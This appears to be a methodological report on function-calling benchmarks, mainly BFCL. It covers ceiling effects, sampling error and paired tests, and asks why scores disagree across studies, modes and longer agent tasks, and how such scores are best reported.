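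The best models score about 90% on BFCL's non-live calls. Of the twelve models with detailed results on LLM Reference, a large Qwen3 model scores highest, at 90.33%, and *Agent-Reflex* reports 90.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. Scores are higher in the easier categories. For example, *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* reports 96% for Qwen3-32B in the "multiple" category. Qwen3-32B's non-live average in that study is 89.4%, but it would be 94.1% if only the Python questions were counted.

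The non-live score no longer separates most models well. Eleven of the twelve models on LLM Reference score between 81.6% and 90.3%, although their overall scores range from 48.7% to 72.4%. Nanbeige4-3B, which has three billion parameters, scores 81.58%, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (81.85%) and o3 (81.94%).

A question helps to compare two models only if one gets it right and the other wrong. Agarwal and colleagues ran eight models on 9,746 test questions pooled from five datasets, including BFCL. All eight models solved the same 26.9% of the questions and none solved another 14.3%, so only the remaining 58.8% could separate any of them. GPT-5.3-chat, the best single model, scored 75.6% overall, which means it solved about 83% of the questions that could separate models. These shares may not hold for BFCL alone, because about 60% of the pool came from another dataset, xLAM-60K. The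 team left out a sixth dataset, Glaive, partly because every model solved the same 74% of its questions.

Questions of middling difficulty separate models best. Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *PluginEval*, tested five models on a Chinese function-calling benchmark with three levels of difficulty. These are the shares of requests that the weakest and strongest models completed correctly:

| Difficulty | Weakest model (%) | Strongest model (%) | Gap (points) |
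|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 74.5 | 93.9 | 19.4 |
| Medium | 31.5 | 65.3 | 33.8 |
| Hard | 2.8 | 10.8 | 8.0 |

The mix of questions also strongly affects scores. When Xu and colleagues raised the share of easy questions from 40% to 60%, the same models' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points, but their ranking barely changed.

Mistakes in the reference answers, like other scoring errors, matter more when models score near the ceiling. If 8 of 400 questions have a reference answer that rejects every correct call, they could account for 8% of the failures of a model that scores 75%, but 40% of the failures of one that scores 95%. A perfect model would get only 98%, and a model that made the same mistakes as the reference answers could score higher.

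Such mistakes can be larger than the gaps between leading models. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. The rejection rate varied between agents by about 2 points, while neighbours on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but so did deleting the same share of passes at random, so their order was mostly noise. Nobody has published a similar correction for BFCL's single-turn leaderboard.

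### Sampling error in large and small sets

Suppose two models score 84% and 86% on the 2,351 single-turn questions that Agarwal and colleagues used. If each model had answered its own random sample of questions, the 95% margin for the difference would be:

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 2,351 + 0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 2,351) ≈ 0.020

The gap of 2 points is about the same size as the margin, so on this calculation it could just about be chance.

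But both models answered the same questions, and a paired test takes account of that. It ignores the questions on which the models agree. Let b be the number that only the better model got right and c the number that only the other model got right. The test, known as McNemar's test, calculates z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c), and a z above 1.96 meets the usual 95% standard. A 2-point gap on 2,351 questions is 47 questions, which could arise in different ways:

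| Only the 86% model right | Only the 84% model right | z |
|---|---|---|
| 324 | 277 | 1.9 |
| 141 | 94 | 3.1 |
| 74 | 27 | 4.7 |

The first row is roughly what two models with unrelated mistakes would produce. Real models tend to fail on the same hard or faulty questions, so the paired test usually gives a clearer result. For example, the 272 new mistakes and 157 corrections in *Small agents should know what their tools do* give a z of 5.6. The test can't be run from a table of percentages because it needs both models' results on each question.

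The live parallel category has 16 questions, so each is worth 6.25 points. A model that answers 12 correctly scores 75%, with a 95% interval of about 51% to 90%. For an exact paired test to show a significant difference between two models, one must get at least six questions right that the other gets wrong, and miss none that the other gets right. That is a gap of 37.5 points, so a reported gain of two or three answers is very weak evidence that one model is better.

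Even the larger categories may contain less information than their size implies. BFCL's 1,053 live multiple questions, for example, seem to form only about 280 groups. For a model that scores 80%, the margin of error would be 2.4 points if every question were independent, and 4.7 points if the model always passed or failed a whole group together. The true margin is probably between the two.

The same model can also give different answers on repeated runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran their questions 20 times on an earlier set of models and found that 10% to 22% of each model's outcomes changed at least once. In BFCL's multi-turn part, Kovalenko and Redchych found that between 22 and 147 of 800 verdicts changed between equivalent runs of the same open model, even though BFCL's default temperature is almost zero. Many of these changes cancel out in the total, but a gap of one or two points between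 single runs is weak evidence that one model is better.

A leaderboard also makes many comparisons at once. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so four or five pairs would probably show a significant difference at the 95% level by chance, even if all the models were equally good. Dong and colleagues deal with this by sorting agents into tiers, in which no agent is significantly worse than the tier's leader. The top ten on SWE-bench Verified form a single tier. BFCL could report its single-turn results the same way.

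### Why GPT-4o beat GPT-5.6-Sol

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, from August 2026, GPT-4o scored 81.9% with JSON calls, while GPT-5.6-Sol, which is newer by well over a year, scored 72.2%. On 309 questions, that is 253 correct answers against 223. The 9.7-point gap exceeds the 6.6-point margin of error for independent samples, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it if this pair is considered alone. However, the study does not correct for the 91 possible comparisons, and the gap would not be statistically significant after a strict correction.

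The wider pattern is more convincing. All seven GPT-5 models in the study scored below GPT-4o, by 2.6 to 15.2 points. Other tests of OpenAI's recent models on BFCL give similar results. On the official leaderboard, GPT-5.2 scores 70.39% on live calls, against 79.42% for the small Nanbeige4-3B, and GPT-5.4 came last of the four models that Xu and colleagues ran on BFCL. These results come from different software, so a fault in one scorer cannot explain them all.

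It is hard to believe that the newer models are simply bad at writing calls. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.8% on the same 309 questions when it wrote scripts instead of JSON. It also got 50 of 52 questions right with JSON in a separate test of chained calls, where GPT-4o got 48. These are some possible causes, with ways to check them:

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model answers the question itself and makes no call | Count the failed replies that contain no call |
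| It writes reasonable values that the reference answer does not list | Have people review failed calls without knowing which model wrote them |
| It makes one call and waits for the result before making the next | Let it continue, and count the calls it makes |
| The reasoning setting, prompt or parser suits the older model | Run both models again with other settings and in prompt mode |
| The older model has learned habits that match BFCL's answers | Write new questions with independent reference answers |
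| It misunderstands more requests | Count the wrong values that reviewers agree are wrong |

Some evidence supports the first cause. Sassella and colleagues read the raw replies of GPT-5 nano, a small model in the same series, and found that it often solved simple maths problems without the tool, which BFCL counts as a failure. The answer alone would satisfy a user who wanted the area of a triangle, but not a developer who needed the call as a record of the calculation.

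Waiting between calls is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.6-Sol, which wrote all the calls at once in 31 of 32 questions that needed 7 to 48 calls. GPT-5 did so in only 23, so waiting or omitting calls may have hurt its performance more.

Contamination is also an unlikely explanation, because the newer models would have had more opportunity to train on BFCL's questions. Skipped calls and unlisted values seem the best guesses, but the published percentages aren't enough to confirm them. That would require reading the roughly 86 calls that GPT-5.6-Sol got wrong, which would take a day or two.

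The choice of questions probably affected the result as well. According to the paper, 128 of its 309 questions (41%) are in the parallel categories, compared with 18% of BFCL's call questions. It also lists 24 live parallel questions, although BFCL has only 16. The ranking on the full benchmark might differ.

### Agreement with longer tasks

*Agent-Reflex* reports BFCL results alongside several tests of longer tasks. In τ²-bench, from the tau-bench family, a model acts as a customer service agent for a simulated user. VitaBench is a newer test of long tasks in services such as deliveries and travel bookings. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in this table:

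| Test (%) | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL non-live | 90.7 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 81.9 |
| BFCL live | 83.1 | 80.9 | 81.1 | 70.4 |
| BFCL multi-turn | 60.8 | 35.4 | 61.4 | 48.5 |
| ACEBench Agent | 70.0 | 54.0 | 82.0 | 68.0 |
| τ²-bench | 85.4 | 26.2 | 84.7 | 80.0 |
| VitaBench | 47.6 | 11.4 | 38.0 | 37.7 |

Qwen3-8B beats GPT-5.2 by more than 8 points on non-live calls and more than 10 on live calls, but trails it by 54 points on τ²-bench. Someone choosing between the two for a customer service agent by single-turn score would pick the much weaker model for that job.

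Live scores agree better with some longer tests than non-live scores do. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the opposite order. The published scores give these correlations:

| Scores from | Longer test | Non-live | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sassella and colleagues, 10 results above 60% non-live | BFCL multi-turn | 0.07 | 0.76 |
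| LLM Reference, 12 models | BFCL multi-turn | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| LLM Reference, 12 models | BFCL web search | −0.03 | −0.41 |
| LLM Reference, 12 models | BFCL memory | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| *Agent-Reflex*, 12 small models | ACEBench Agent | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| *Agent-Reflex*, 12 small models | τ²-bench | −0.03 | 0.41 |

With so few models, only the correlations of 0.76 and 0.69 are statistically significant at the usual level. Many of the small models in *Agent-Reflex* are also versions of Qwen3-8B, so they are not independent. The LLM Reference correlations are probably too low because all twelve models come from the top 29 places on the overall leaderboard. A model with poor single-turn scores can only rank that high by doing well on the longer tasks, which lowers the correlation.

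Low single-turn scores predict failure on longer tasks much more reliably than high ones predict success. Sassella and colleagues tested six models that scored below 40% on live calls, and none got more than 0.1% on multi-turn tasks. Among models that scored above 60%, multi-turn results varied widely. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same on non-live calls (84.5% and 84.2%), but Llama got 0.4% on multi-turn tasks and Qwen3-8B got 30.8%. This makes sense because a model needs to write individual calls correctly to complete a longer task, but it also has to keep track of the conversation.

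One exception among the low scorers was gpt-oss-20b, which scored only 33.8% on non-live calls but 26.5% on multi-turn tasks. It got zero on every parallel question because of a known problem with its response format, so its low non-live score was a poor measure of its ability.

Single-turn questions can also reveal damage that doesn't show up in other tests, such as the accidental refusals in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. But a failure may not show up in the non-live score. In *TIER* (2026), a study of rewards for training models to use tools, one version of Qwen3-8B kept a non-live score of 84.1%, only 4.7 points below the original model, while its multi-turn score fell from 33.4% to 0.4%. The other single-turn scores did show the problem, as its live score dropped to 44.0% and its irrelevance score to 0.8%.

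Longer tasks make up 70% of BFCL's overall score, so its agreement with agent benchmarks is not evidence about single-turn questions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) compared the overall score with the average of nine agent benchmarks for seven models. The two measures put 15 of the 21 possible pairs of models in the same order, a Kendall correlation of 0.43 with a 95% interval from −0.28 to 0.84. After a statistical adjustment for differences in how people had tested the models, 18 pairs agreed (0.71).

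Function-calling tests sometimes rank the same models differently. In *PluginEval*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat GPT-5.4 by 5 points on BFCL but lost by 16 points on NexusRaven, another function-calling test.

### When two BFCL scores are not comparable

LLM Reference and *Agent-Reflex* both give GPT-5.2 a score on BFCL version 4. One is 55.87% and the other is 62.9%:

| Part | LLM Reference (%) | *Agent-Reflex* (%) |
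|---|---|---|
| Non-live | 81.85 | 81.9 |
| Live | 70.39 | 70.4 |
| Web search | 75.50 | 75.5 |
| Memory | 45.81 | 45.8 |
| Multi-turn | 28.12 | 48.5 |
| Irrelevance | 79.42 | 88.7 |
| **Overall** | **55.87** | **62.9** |

Four of the six parts are the same. The whole difference in the totals comes from the higher multi-turn score, which adds 6.1 points, and the higher irrelevance score, which adds 0.9. A different mode or a later run could have changed those two parts. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that the model had improved, or that single-turn calls contributed to the difference.

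*Close the Loop* (2025), a study of generated training data, reports another score for GPT-5.2, 60.4% on version 3. Its researchers used the older version because they got a score of zero on every new test in version 4. Version 3 has no web search or memory tests, so its total score measures a different set of abilities from version 4's.

The choice of questions can matter just as much. GPT-5.4 scored 68.6% on BFCL in *PluginEval* and 79.3% in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*. All 309 questions in the second study need a function call, while the percentages in *PluginEval* are consistent with 690 questions that need a call and 310 that don't. On the questions that need a call, GPT-5.4 scored only 60.0% in *PluginEval*, which widens the gap between the studies from about 11 points to about 19. Differences in the questions, prompts and scorers could all have contributed.

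Mode also changes scores within a single study. Sassella and colleagues ran GPT-5 nano in both modes and found that it did better on non-live calls in prompt mode (76.7% against 65.4%) but far better on multi-turn tasks in native mode (37.0% against 0.8%). Reporting only the better mode's score for each part gives a combination that no single setup achieved. ACEBench scores can also come from different modes. *MUA-RL* (2025), a study of training agents through conversations with simulated users, changed the code to run ACEBench's Agent tasks in native mode.

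Scores differ between papers even for a model and a part of the benchmark with the same name. Qwen3-8B's non-live score is 84.2% in Sassella and colleagues' tests, 88.8% in *TIER* and 90.2% in *Agent-Reflex*. This 6-point spread is larger than many improvements that papers report, so a new method's score should be compared with a baseline run on the same software, not one copied from another paper.

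More questions would not solve this. Hardy and colleagues studied how reliably agent benchmarks rank models when the surrounding software varies. If the number of questions is unlimited, reliability still has a ceiling:

highest reliability = V ÷ (V + W ÷ k)

V is the variance between models that persists across setups, W is the variance that comes from some setups suiting some models better, and k is the number of setups. If V and W are equal, one setup can give a reliability of at most 0.5, two can give 0.67 and four can give 0.8. In the nine benchmarks studied, adding tasks without limit would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and software were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. BFCL was not one of the nine benchmarks, but its two modes could also suit different models. Running every model in both modes would probably make the ranking more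 reliable than adding another thousand questions in one mode.

### What developers report now

Several developers of open-weight models still quote BFCL. LLM Reference collected these version 4 scores from model cards in October and November 2026:

| Developer | Model | Score (%) | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | Sarvam-105B | 62.4 | Reasoning on; three live multiple questions left out |
| Aleph Alpha | Kolibri-1 | 61.4 | High reasoning effort |
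| InclusionAI | LLaDA2.2-flash | 60.8 | Run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Nano | 53.8 | Reasoning on |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-4B | 50.3 | Mode not stated |

These appear to be overall scores, so they depend mainly on longer tasks. The settings differ so much that the order in the table means little.

Leading laboratories increasingly report results on agent tasks in their technical reports and system cards. Hardy and colleagues give SWE-bench and τ-bench as examples, citing Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. The choice of tests changes quickly. Dong and colleagues examined 57 cards for flagship models from seven laboratories and found that only a third of a card's agent results were comparable with the same laboratory's previous card. Developers who want to compare the newest models on single-turn calls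 will often have to run the test themselves.

A usable report of a BFCL or ACEBench score should state:

- the benchmark version and the exact software release, as Kovalenko and Redchych do with bfcl-eval 2026.3.23
- the categories, the number of questions in each, the language for ACEBench, and any questions left out
- the exact model version, its reasoning setting and its temperature
- native or prompt mode, along with the prompt, server program and parser
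- any changes to the scorer or the reference answers
- the score for each category and the formula for the average
- the number of runs and a margin of error
- how many replies contained no call, or a call that the parser could not read
- which scores the researchers measured and which they copied from elsewhere

Researchers should also publish the model's reply and the verdict for each question. Anyone could then run a paired test, score the calls under different rules, or find out why an older model scored higher than a newer one.
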